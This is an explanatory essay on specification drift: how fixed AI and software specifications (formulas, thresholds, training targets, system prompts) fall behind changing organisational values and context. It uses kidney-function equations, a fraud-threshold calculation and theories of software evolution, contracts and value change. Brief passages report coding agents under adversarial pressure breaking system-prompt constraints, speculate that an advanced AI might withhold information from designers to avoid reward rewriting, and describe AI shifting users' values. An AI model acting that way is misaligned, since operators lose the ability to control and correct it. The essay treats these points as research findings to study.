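# Specification drift: how a fixed AI system specification falls out of line with a changing organisation

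## What specification drift is, and what it is not

On 23 September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all laboratories in the United States immediately replace older kidney function formulas that adjusted for the patient's race with one that does not. In *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024) found that 65.8% of surveyed laboratories had done so by 2023. In *From Equation to Equity*, McGovern (October 2026) reported that some health systems still had testing machines that used the older formulas and were not easy to update.

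Those machines work as their makers intended, but the profession has changed its view of what they should calculate. This is an example of specification drift, the growing gap between a specification that has stayed the same and what the organisation would now want the system to do. A specification is everything that determines what a deployed system is meant to do, whether rules, thresholds, a training target, an objective or written instructions. The definition applies to simple and sophisticated systems alike, so it covers a formula in a blood analyser as well as an AI agent.

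The gap can open in two ways. A value change is a change in what the organisation wants, or in how it weighs one aim or harm against another. The kidney specialists' rejection of race as an input is a value change. A context change leaves the organisation's values the same but alters the law, the population, working practice or the surroundings, so that the same specification has different effects. For example, a bank's fraud filter that flags customers for shopping online at midday on a weekday would have caught quite different sorts of people in 2019 and in the spring of 2020. The label can depend on whose values are in question. When a parliament rewrites a benefits statute, that is a value change for the legislators but a context change for the office that pays the benefits.

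A system can also change its own context. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit future situations that the system's own operation creates. In one of its illustrations, developers train an AI system to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Later the system becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing. The old wording permits these explanations, although its writers wanted to rule them out. The argument is conceptual, and illustrations of this kind cannot support a claim about every fixed encoding, but the mechanism is plausible for systems that millions of people use.

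Organisations lived with ageing rules long before automation, largely because the people who applied the rules used judgement. Street-level workers (front-line public employees, such as social workers or benefits officers, who apply policy to individual cases) have some discretion over how, or whether, a rule applies. Where a computer system only recommends a decision, staff may also be able to override it and decide differently. The clinicians in McGovern's account did something close to this when they advised colleagues with old machines to send samples to a laboratory at least once a year. A specification resembles an incomplete contract, which does not say what should happen in every circumstance, and software that applies the specification literally will not fill the gaps.

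### The forms a specification takes

The simplest form of specification is a coded rule, which is an equation or if-then condition that programmers write into software. The race-based kidney formula, for example, calculated a number from a blood measurement and a few facts about the patient.

A score threshold is the value at which a score leads to some action or classification. For kidney function, a threshold of 60 (millilitres per minute, per 1.73 square metres of body surface) separates two stages of kidney disease and affects who receives a diagnosis. A threshold's effect can change even when its value stays the same. *When equations disagree* compared formulas for estimating kidney function on one cohort. It found that after a switch from the 2009 formula to the race-free 2021 formula, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease, although the threshold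 was still 60.

Machine-learning systems also have a training target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict or maximise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 research papers, gives the example of a social media user who at first wants entertainment, which the platform's recommender engine provides. Later the user wants to protect their mental health and stop clicking carelessly. If engineers trained the engine to predict what entertains the user, it will keep doing that, perhaps very accurately.

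The newest form is the written instruction to a language model. An operator can put standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before any user's request. Programmers who work with AI coding agents often keep similar instructions for a project in a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads. Suppose a shop's system prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above 50 euros. If the shop raises its limit to 100 euros and nobody edits the prompt, the model will keep sending customers to the manager for refunds between 50 and 100 euros.

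Some of these forms are much easier to inspect and repair than others. Anyone with access can read the refund instruction and correct it in a minute. A training target has no text to correct, so people can see it only through the system's outputs and must retrain the model to change it. Many deployed systems combine several forms, such as a trained model that produces a score, a threshold that sorts the scores and coded rules for what happens next. One part can go out of date while the others are still up to date.

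### A test for drift

A case counts as specification drift only if the specification was acceptable to the organisation when it was adopted and a later change, which can be dated, made it unacceptable. Without this test, almost any system that was bad from the start could seem, in hindsight, like a good one that became outdated.

The kidney formula passes this test. Laboratories had used equations with a race variable for more than 20 years, and the recommendation to drop it came on a known day. The test concerns the standards the organisation held when it adopted the specification, not whether those standards were good. The formula would therefore pass even if it had been wrong all along. Charles and colleagues come close to this view, since they hold that race is a social construct with no place in the assessment of kidney disease, and they may well be right. The distinction matters because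 closer scrutiny before launch can catch a system that already breaks the organisation's standards, but not a decision that people will make ten years later.

A specification is not "acceptable to the organisation" just because somebody senior approved it, since the organisation's standards include the law that binds it. For this reason, two scandals that often come up in discussions of outdated automated systems are mostly not examples of drift. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by spreading annual income evenly over fortnights, was unlawful from the start. The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 found that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not fit the legislation. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority reclaimed whole years of benefit over small errors. A parliamentary committee concluded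 in December 2020 that officials, legislators and courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law while the policy was running. One part of the Dutch case does involve a datable change, because the highest administrative court retreated from its strict reading of the statute in October 2019.

Because the test requires a date for the change, it misses slow changes. *The Specification Trap* describes how the meaning of "honesty" shifts as AI-written text becomes common, and no one could name the day on which that happened. Slow changes like this may be the most frequent kind, so a count of cases that pass the test will be too low. However, a date makes it possible to tell drift from a change of story after the fact, and to measure drift by the number of months between the change and the revision.

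### Performance drift, goal drift and departures from the design

Performance drift, which engineers usually call model drift, is a fall over time in how well a model predicts the outcome it was built to predict. Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024) give three causes in the IBM explainer *What is model drift?*. The relationship between inputs and outcome may change, as when the Covid-19 pandemic raised sales of exercise equipment and emptied hotels. The mix of inputs may change, for example when older people start using a website that began with a young audience. Somebody upstream may also change the data format, say from dollars to euros, without telling the model's owners.

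The usual detectors for performance drift cannot register a value change. One that Holdsworth and colleagues describe is the population stability index, which compares how a feature was distributed in two sets of data. Its standard formula is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of cases in category $i$ in the old data and $a_i$ the share in the new. If over-60s go from 20% of a website's users to 40%, the index comes to about 0.20. If the website's owners decide overnight that they no longer want to maximise clicks, and the users stay the same, it comes to exactly zero. Retraining on fresh data, a common repair for performance drift, can even make matters worse here, because with the same target the model gets better at something the organisation has stopped wanting. The two problems can of course arrive together. A new law may change both how people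 behave and what an agency is trying to achieve.

In goal drift, an AI agent moves away from instructions that have not changed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used the term for AIs whose goals shift as they adapt to a changing environment, much as people acquire and lose goals over their lives. Recent work uses it in a narrower sense that can be tested. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) set constraints in the system prompts of coding agents, then put the agents under adversarial pressure that appealed to a competing value such as privacy or security. The agents tended to break the constraints more often over time, even though the operator still wanted them followed.

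In specification drift, the operator has changed, while the agent may still be following its specification perfectly. An anonymous online note, *Specification Drift*, instead uses the phrase for goal drift, in which an agent "effectively forgets its original specification" during a long task. It recommends building the surrounding software to remind the agent of the specification at regular intervals. This is sensible advice for goal drift, but it would make specification drift worse, because an agent with an outdated specification would follow it more faithfully after each reminder.

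The boundary is harder to draw when the original instructions were incomplete. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that prompts that omit relevant constraints may expose agents to ambiguity-driven drift. Such an omission is specification drift if the organisation adopted the constraint after writing the prompt and never added it. If the constraint already applied when the prompt was written, the prompt was incomplete, and the case is not specification drift however the agent behaves later.

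Software engineers also use the phrase for code, or a running system, that departs from its own design document, and this is probably the use a reader will meet most often in industry writing. Shah (2025), in *Spec-Driven AI Code Generation With Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from a company that sells AI coding tools, claims that the specifications of companies' programming interfaces drift from the code "within weeks". *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) calls the same thing silent drift and attributes it to developers who change the code, put off updating the document, and never get round to it. The automated tests still pass because they check the code, not whether it matches the document. The observation is decades old, and an earlier name for the problem was architectural erosion.

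*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a stranger case, which it calls specification drift, in a system with six specified AI personas. After the system moved to a new development environment, an AI assistant there had apparently replaced three of the personas with three that nobody had specified. The original specification was still what the designers wanted, but the deployed system no longer matched it. The paper's useful lesson is that someone must check that the deployed specification is the intended one, as well as checking behaviour against it.

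A stale design document can become a case of specification drift. While it only describes the software, the code determines what the system does and the document is simply wrong. But if a coding agent takes the document as its instructions, as *The Spec Growth Engine* warns, the document helps determine what the agent does. The document was accurate when written, but the project changed on a recorded date, and the agent now builds to a plan the team has abandoned.

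### How fast the surroundings change

McKinlay and colleagues distinguish three speeds at which the values relevant to a system can change. Context changes fastest, sometimes between one decision and the next. Their example is a social care robot that may need to behave quite differently with a patient and with a care professional, and has to adjust in the time it takes to move between rooms. Stakeholders change more slowly, either because different people gain a stake in the system or because the same people start to want something else, like the social media user above. The values of the wider society change slowest, over years, decades or centuries. Duelling was once an accepted way to answer an insult to one's honour and is now illegal in many countries, though people still understand honour as a value.

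The ordering is reasonable, but it comes from a synthesis of other people's papers, which a single researcher coded, and the review does not measure any of the rates. Its fastest category also doesn't fit the test for drift well. A robot that cannot tell a patient from a nurse had that fault on the day it arrived, since both were already in the building. Movement between familiar situations calls for a better specification at the outset. A context change counts as drift when the range of situations itself changes, for example because the care home opens a dementia ward.

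Slow social change can reach an organisation abruptly. American laboratories reported race-adjusted results for two decades while opinion about race in medicine shifted. Then a task force first convened in 2020 asked all of them to stop at once. The owners of an AI system may therefore notice nothing for years and then find its specification out of date within a day.

The three speeds call for different precautions. McKinlay and colleagues recommend regularly reassessing what stakeholders want, though they concede that nobody knows how often to do this, and that frequent questioning would demand users' attention and intrude on their privacy. For changes in society at large, they emphasise being able to modify or replace the system when needed, and they cite the number of legacy systems still in use as a reason not to take this ability for granted.

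## Why theory expects a fixed specification to fall behind

Theories from software engineering, the economics of contracts, the philosophy of technology, and AI alignment all predict that a fixed specification will go out of date, but they support different conclusions about how serious the problem is and who can fix it.

### Lehman's law of continuing change

In the 1970s Meir Lehman, who had studied IBM's programming process, and Laszlo Belady began to formulate laws of how large programs change. *A model of large program development* gives an early version of their first law, which holds that a system in use keeps changing until people judge it cheaper to freeze it and build another. Under the 1980 wording, which Rickard quotes in *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program that implements a specification and reflects some other reality "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively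 less useful".

Lehman did not apply the law to every program. Some programs are judged only against an exact specification. An example is a program that finds the ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If the output meets that description, it is correct, and no event outside the computer can make it wrong. Other programs mechanise a human or social activity, such as paying benefits. Users of a benefits program care whether the money reaches the right people, and the program can match its specification and still fail at that. Weather forecasting programs fall in between. Colyer explains in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* that when the real-world results of a program in this middle class disappoint, the program has to change even though the problem has not.

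Almost every AI system that an organisation deploys automates some human activity, yet it is easy to test one as if its task were fixed, like a chess puzzle. If a test checks only that a shop's refund assistant follows its prompt, the assistant will still pass after the shop has raised its refund limit, even though the prompt gives the old one.

Godfrey (2013) recalls Lehman's remark that "The moment you install that program, the environment changes", and adds that nobody can anticipate all the complexities of the real world anyway. In *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution*, Lehman (2005) later emphasised that all software contains assumptions, often unwritten, and that events gradually make them false. The refund prompt, for instance, assumes that a manager is on duty whenever the assistant is in use.

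The evidence for the law is good but limited. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reported that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight laws that Lehman eventually proposed on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program.

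However, Neamtiu and colleagues chose programs that developers were actively maintaining, so their sample could hardly include one that nobody changed. Their results show that people keep changing software they care about, but not how quickly a program becomes less useful when left alone, which is the half of the law that matters for specification drift. Their measures also count edits to the code, so they barely distinguish fixing a bug from changing the program's purpose.

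Lehman did not think of these as laws of nature. In another paper from the same year, Lehman (1980) pointed out that programs change only when people change them, in response to fault reports and user requests. The law therefore predicts pressure to revise but does not guarantee that anyone will respond, and specification drift occurs when nobody does.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

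A contract also has to guide conduct in circumstances that its drafters have not seen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the economics of contracts with reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A reward function likewise assigns a value to each combination of state and action. Economists have long thought that complete contracts are impossible in practice, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are also "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

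The paper gives several reasons why contracts are incomplete, most of which have a counterpart in AI. Drafters cannot think of every circumstance, and neither can reward designers. Thinking of more circumstances and writing them down takes time that the parties may prefer to save. Some conditions cannot be described unambiguously or proved to a court, much as some rewards require learning that no known technique can achieve. A party may also keep quiet about a contingency because mentioning it would reveal something to the other side. This last reason applies less well to AI, since designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. However, the paper speculates that an advanced system might withhold information from its designers to stop them rewriting its reward.

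Contracts can also be incomplete on purpose. Parties who expect to know more later may leave a gap and plan to renegotiate or let a court fill it. The equivalent for AI is to release a system with a rough reward and plan to improve it.

Most of these reasons explain why a specification is incomplete on its first day, not why it drifts. Planned renegotiation is more closely connected with drift, because leaving a gap only makes sense if somebody comes back to fill it. In a commercial contract somebody usually does, since a supplier who is losing money on the old terms will ask for new ones. A fraud filter loses nothing when its threshold is outdated, and the honest customers who are investigated as a result may not know that the threshold exists. An organisation can therefore adopt a rough specification, intending to revise it, and still be using it ten years later.

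Revising a specification also requires someone who can make the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the ability to carry it out. A hospital's board may have the right to abandon a formula, for example, while only the manufacturer of its testing machines can change the software.

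People often manage without renegotiating a contract because it includes implied terms, which are unwritten obligations supplied by law, custom or the evident purpose of the agreement. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, because there were none when the firm hired her. She still walks round it, because if she broke it she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Front-line staff fill such gaps for organisations all the time, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

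A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about a broken vase, unless the patients regarded it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community would condemn and avoid doing it, rather than machines with a particular community's norms built in.

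This proposal seems more achievable than it did in 2018, because language models trained on a great deal of human writing can often guess that people care about vases. But implied terms come from law and custom, which a whole community shares, so the refund assistant couldn't learn from them that one shop raised its limit last Tuesday. An AI system with excellent common sense could still apply an outdated specification if nobody told it about the change.

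### The ways in which values change

The vase made the worker's contract incomplete without changing anybody's values. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has focused on cases where the values themselves change. Designers who try to build values such as privacy or safety into technology have tended to choose a list of values early and treat it as final. In response, van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) proposed a taxonomy of value change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023), by Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues including van de Poel, describes five types.

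A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in energy technology, and an objective written before then will have no term for it. A familiar value can also become relevant to a technology for the first time. Designers of wind turbines had aimed mainly at sustainability, but studies then found that the noise could harm the mental health of people living nearby, so health became a design goal too.

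Values can also change in priority. Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, then gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. An automated decision system would need different weights or a different threshold after a shift like this.

The meaning of a value may change too. People now tend to think of privacy in terms of data, whereas they once thought more often of physical space, such as a room of one's own. Such changes cause problems for machine learning because the labels on old training data record the old meaning. Finally, people may derive new requirements from a value even when its meaning and priority haven't changed. The European Union's ban on battery cages for hens, for example, may show only that Europeans had come to expect something more specific from farmers, not that they cared more about animal welfare than before.

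Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish value change from value conflict. A fraud team that wants to catch every cheat and never bother an honest customer has a constant value conflict, but its values change only when it starts to weigh those aims differently.

Some of the five types can happen without anyone wanting anything new. The owners of a wind farm may have cared about their neighbours' health all along and only learned a fact about noise. For a farmer, the ban on battery cages is a change in the law, and so a context change. The taxonomy is still a useful list of the ways a specification can go out of date, and it would prompt an organisation to look beyond new rules, the most obvious one.

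The taxonomy doesn't predict when any of this will happen. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) reviews a long disagreement among social scientists about how fast values change. Geert Hofstede held that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. Ronald Inglehart thought that people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mostly as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found faster change after financial crises, terrorist attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic. Van de Poel concludes that "there are no general laws governing value change", although similar mechanisms may operate in several cases.

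These theories are about people and societies, and an organisation can change its priorities much faster by appointing a new director. Even the most conservative psychological theory allows for drift. Shalom Schwartz held that the same ten basic values exist everywhere and that no new ones can appear, but he accepted that their relative importance can change. That change alone can make a threshold in the specification wrong for an organisation it once suited.

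### A fraud threshold, before and after a change of priorities

Suppose an insurer uses a model that scores each claim by its estimated probability of fraud. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 score 0.6, 200 score 0.3 and 700 score 0.05. The model is calibrated, meaning its scores match the actual frequencies of fraud, so these groups contain 60, 60 and 35 fraudulent claims. Staff check every claim that scores above a threshold.

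Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a wrongful check on an honest customer (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fraud (a false negative). If a claim has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, checking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Checking is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

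The fraction on the right is the best threshold. At first the insurer considers a missed fraud four times as bad as a wrongful check, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Staff check the 300 claims that score 0.3 or 0.6.

Then the insurer starts taking wrongful checks more seriously, perhaps after hearing from families who waited months for payment after a fire. A wrongful check now costs 4, the same as a missed fraud. The best threshold becomes 4/8, or 0.5, so staff should check only the 100 claims that score 0.6.

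| Threshold and costs | Claims checked | Wrongful checks | Missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, original costs | 300 | 180 | 35 | 320 |
| 0.2, new costs (frozen system) | 300 | 180 | 35 | 860 |
| 0.5, new costs (revised system) | 100 | 40 | 95 | 540 |

The frozen system costs 860 and the revised one 540. The total would have risen by 220 even with the revised threshold, because the insurer now gives more weight to each wrongful check. The other 320 of the increase comes from not revising the threshold, and all of it arises in the middle group of 200 claims. Checking those claims inconveniences 140 honest customers, at a cost of 560, while leaving them unchecked would let through 60 frauds, at a cost of 240.

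The usual measures of a model's quality would show nothing wrong, because only the insurer's view of wrongful checks and missed frauds has changed, and the data doesn't record that view. The scores are still calibrated, since 60% of the claims that score 0.6 are still fraudulent. The ranking is as accurate as before, because a fraudulent claim picked at random still outscores an honest one about 80% of the time (counting a tie as half). The numbers of wrongful checks and missed frauds are also the same.

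Suppose instead that the costs stay at 1 and 4 but the context changes, and fraud in the middle group falls from 30% to 10%, perhaps because the police have broken up a gang. Checking the group now means 180 wrongful checks, at a cost of 180, while leaving it alone would mean 20 missed frauds, at a cost of 80. The threshold of 0.2 is still right, but the scores are wrong. Anyone monitoring calibration would notice, because the model predicts 60 frauds in this group and staff find only 20. Chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 13 from the prediction. If engineers retrain the model on recent claims, these claims should score about 0.1 and staff will stop checking them.

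Calibration monitoring works here only because staff check the middle group and so learn which of its claims are fraudulent. If fraud instead rose in the lowest group, which nobody checks, the insurer would need to investigate a random sample to find out.

Not every change of priorities makes the threshold outdated. With these three groups, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.29 lead to identical decisions, so the cost the insurer assigns to a wrongful check could rise from 1 to about 1.7 before any decision should change. Real scores are spread more smoothly, so a small change in the costs would usually affect a few claims, but those would be close calls, and mistakes about them would do little harm. The theory predicts serious losses only when the organisation's priorities have changed a lot or when a great many cases sit near the threshold.

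Most organisations have probably never written down costs like these, but every threshold $t$ implies a ratio between them of $(1-t)/t$, or 4 to 1 for a threshold of 0.2. A manager who knows nothing about machine learning can say whether a missed fraud still seems four times as bad as a wrongful check.

### The Specification Trap and the problem of closure

*The Specification Trap* claims that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a list of principles in plain language, is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous and meets new situations. This is a much broader claim than the fraud example can support, and the paper bases it on three older philosophical problems.

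One reason is David Hume's observation that facts alone do not tell us what ought to be the case. Developers train many AI systems on records of what people chose, and those choices could reflect a deep conviction or a passing whim. Another is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the insurer was wrong to put wrongful suspicion and lost money on a single scale, whatever numbers it chose. The last reason is that a system's own operation creates situations for which nobody designed its values.

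The paper argues that the known remedies for these problems undermine one another. For example, engineers can respect pluralism by keeping several objectives separate, but the system must eventually choose one action, and that choice implicitly weights the objectives. Meanwhile, running the system may be changing what each objective means.

Hume's and Berlin's problems would affect a new specification as much as an old one, so they give no reason to expect drift. Only the problem of new situations depends on time passing, and the paper's examples of it don't show how soon a fixed specification will fail.

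The paper's more useful idea is that the problem is closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs, rather than specifications as such. According to the paper, developers can help by regularly retraining their systems or rewriting the principles, but each update replaces one snapshot with another, and the system pursues a fixed target in between. The paper proposes an "open" specification, whose basic concepts would develop through continuous interaction with people.

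This objection to regular updates seems too strict for the organisations discussed here. If the shop edits its prompt on the day it changes the refund limit, the new snapshot is adequate. The paper concedes that a closed specification is often adequate for "tools", meaning bounded systems with a specific task and outside monitoring. This is reasonable, but the problem remains, because even a tool as bounded as the kidney formula went out of date.

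The paper acknowledges that under an open specification, a system's values could develop in ways people would not want and could not easily detect, or somebody could manipulate the process. It also acknowledges that the rules for monitoring such a system might themselves become closed, and that critics may fairly call "open specification" a placeholder for a solution. The paper therefore gives good reason to keep revising specifications, but much less reason to think that regular revision is insufficient.

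### Systems that move the values people judge them by

In the fraud example, the insurer changed its priorities for reasons unrelated to the model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes another possibility, performative target shift, in which an AI system influences the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it. For instance, people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

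The term "performative target shift" adapts an idea from machine learning called performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it forecasts. Großmann also discusses a similar loop in predictive policing, where the system changes the evidence. If a model sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the new data lead the model to send still more police. In performative target shift the system instead changes the standard, so better evidence would not correct the problem.

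Bate and Lloyd (2026) argue in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* that generative AI can alter what people in ordinary workplaces accept as a good reason, because it can produce a professional-sounding reason for anything in seconds. It writes the summaries, policy drafts and justifications with which organisations explain themselves. The shift can happen without anyone breaking a rule or deciding to change anything. A manager who wants to avoid a hard conversation might have AI draft an employee's performance feedback, which then reads more smoothly but makes it harder to tell who made the judgement. A sole trader might use it to answer customers and come to think of good service as an instant reply rather than careful attention.

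Bate and Lloyd's opinion article offers examples rather than data. Their main precedent is that social media changed what younger people regard as private, which is believable, though other things were changing at the same time. Showing that AI had changed an organisation's values would require measuring those values before and after it adopted AI, and ideally doing the same in similar organisations that did not adopt it.

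If they are right, the gap between the organisation's wishes and the specification shrinks when the system moves those wishes towards its own behaviour. The sole trader is happier with her software every year, though it may be as far as ever from what she meant by good service before she bought it. *The Specification Trap* gives a similar example, in which an assistant must obtain users' consent before it takes important steps. The rule stays the same and the assistant always follows it, but users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused.

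Experience with a technology can also widen the gap by turning people against the way it was set up to work. Van Der Weij and colleagues recall that many people first wanted social media platforms to protect free speech and otherwise leave users alone. After fake news and political polarisation had spread on those platforms, truth and preventing harm became important too.

Großmann recommends judging a system against intentions or other targets fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. Otherwise people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes impossible to disprove. This approach works well for finding out whether a system has changed its users' values, but not for deciding whether the system is still fit for use, because the target may be out of date after ten years. An organisation therefore needs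 to compare the system with both its original wishes and its current needs, and it can make the first comparison only if it wrote those wishes down and dated them.

### The case for fixed rules

There is a serious case that a gap between the specification and the organisation's current wishes is often a benefit, though it has looked like a fault so far, and that organisations should be slow to close it.

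People can plan around a rule that stays the same. A customer who knows which claims an insurer will check can keep the right receipts, and a lawyer can advise her. Contract economics gives a related reason to keep terms fixed. If either side can reopen the terms at any time, each has to worry that the other will take advantage of it once it has invested in the relationship. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also report Aghion and Tirole's result that an agent may put more effort into learning about its job when its principal has credibly committed not to intervene.

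Fixed rules also treat similar cases the same way. If the insurer adjusted its threshold whenever the board's priorities changed, it could investigate a claim with a score of 0.3 in March and pay one with the same score in April. The customers would have a legitimate complaint, even if the threshold suited the board's priorities in both months.

Above all, a fixed rule can protect a principle from the people who currently run the organisation. Constitutions are hard to amend for much the same reason. Principles can erode through many small, convenient exceptions, none of which seems worth resisting, and this is the process that worries Bate and Lloyd. New managers can also abandon them. Suppose the insurer's next management wants to discourage claims and puts the cost of a wrongful check at only 0.2. The best threshold then falls below 0.05, and staff will check all 1,000 claims, including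 845 from honest customers. A threshold frozen at 0.2 would spare 665 of those customers, and only the new managers would call it outdated.

These arguments strongly support making revision slow, public and difficult for one person to push through, but they give weaker support for never revising at all. A rule whose wording stays the same can treat people differently as circumstances change. After fraud in the middle group fell from 30% to 10%, the old scores would still bring investigations to that group, even though nine in ten of its claimants were now honest. Customers can also plan around a new rule if the insurer announces it in good time. And protecting a rule from bad managers also makes it harder for good managers to correct a bad principle. American laboratories, for example, reported race-adjusted kidney results under a stable rule for two decades.

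Van de Poel distinguishes whether values have changed from whether the change was an improvement. Specification drift concerns only the first question. Evidence of drift shows that an organisation has moved away from its specification, but someone still has to decide which of the two is right.

### A specification that cannot go out of date

All of these theories face the objection that an organisation could write a specification such as "do what the organisation now wants" instead of listing rules. That wording would never need to change, because "now" always refers to the present.

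The sentence itself cannot go out of date, but no system can follow it without some way to find out what the organisation wants. Somebody must decide which documents count, who has the final say and how often the system should check. These decisions are part of the specification, and they can become outdated too. If the assistant consults the staff handbook and the shop moves its refund policy to a new website, the assistant will follow an old policy while trying to do what the shop currently wants. Großmann makes a similar point about a proposal to align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. He considers it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but notes that people must then define the fair process.

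It is also unclear who "the organisation" is. The insurer's fraud team might put the cost of a wrongful check at 1, while its complaints team puts it at 4. How the system handles the 200 claims in the middle group then depends on which team's figure it uses. Averaging the two costs gives 2.5 and a threshold of about 0.38, which produces the same decision as the complaints team's figure on every claim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individual preferences alone, and that people must make collective judgements about which values to pursue. An organisation makes such judgements through its procedures and hierarchy, both of which change.

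A system might infer the organisation's wishes from how its staff behave instead of asking them. This is risky because of a phenomenon Van de Poel describes, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in a group may follow a norm they privately dislike, because each believes the others approve of it and would punish a breach. If every claims handler demands three forms of identification but thinks it absurd, a system that learned from their behaviour would conclude that the organisation wants all three.

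Finally, a system that always serves current wishes loses the protection of fixed rules. It would carry out the new managers' plan to check all 1,000 claims on the day they arrived. It would also have no earlier standard for detecting whether it had changed its users' wishes itself.

The objection does contain a good practical idea. If the shop keeps its refund limit in a database and the assistant looks it up for every request, changing the limit there changes the assistant's behaviour at once. The instruction to consult that database remains fixed. It needs revision far less often than the limit does, but it still needs it sometimes, for example when the shop replaces the database and leaves the old one running.

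## How staff keep rules current without rewriting them

Rules for human staff go out of date just as rules for software do, but an office with outdated manuals can still treat people roughly as its managers want. Suppose the shop that raised its refund limit from 50 to 100 euros still has a card by the till showing the old limit. A cashier who heard about the change at a morning meeting will ignore the card, so it may stay there for months without doing any harm.

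The cashier's adjustment involves four steps. She notices that the rule no longer fits. She works out what the rule is for, so she knows which refunds still need a manager. She uses her latitude to depart from the card. Finally, she answers for the departure, perhaps by telling the manager, so others learn of it and somebody replaces the card. These steps are a convenient way to organise research from several fields. They are not an established theory, and people may combine or skip some of them.

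### Noticing that a rule no longer fits

Staff often notice a bad fit before they can explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. An experienced benefits officer may sense that something is wrong with a claim even though the form is complete. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, count tacit knowledge as part of a public servant's professional expertise. They add that as novices gain confidence, they become more aware of when they need further details or a supervisor's advice, which suggests that people learn on the job to notice a bad fit.

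Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes something similar in software companies. An engineer who has spent years at a company knows conventions that nobody wrote down. A skilled newcomer has to guess at them, and spends weeks or months breaking them and being corrected by senior colleagues. Bakal argues that AI agents go through the same cycle when they start work on a company's code.

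Tacit knowledge helps most with context changes, because staff see those in their daily work. It is less useful when a board changes its priorities in private. The cashier knew about the new limit only because somebody told her, and offices spread such news through meetings, emails and gossip, which seldom reach the software. Experience can also mislead staff. A fraud investigator with twenty years' practice might well have flagged weekday midday shopping in the spring of 2020, just as an old fraud filter would have.

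### Reading the purpose of a rule

The worker who walked round the vase was following an implied term of her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give another example, in which a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Implied terms also have limits. The worker must avoid breaking things, but she need not finish the job if her employer locks her out. Both sides can work this out beforehand because they expect a neutral process to fill any gaps in the contract. So when she departs from the wording of her instructions, she is predicting what a fair outsider would say, which is more demanding than doing whatever she thinks best.

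The political scientist Michael Lipsky, who introduced the term "street-level bureaucracy" in a 1969 working paper, argued that much of the power over policy lies with the public employees who apply it, such as police officers, teachers and judges. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, summarise his idea of discretion as deciding not to enforce a policy exactly as written, in order to achieve the organisation's goal. A worker who does this may seem to be failing at the task.

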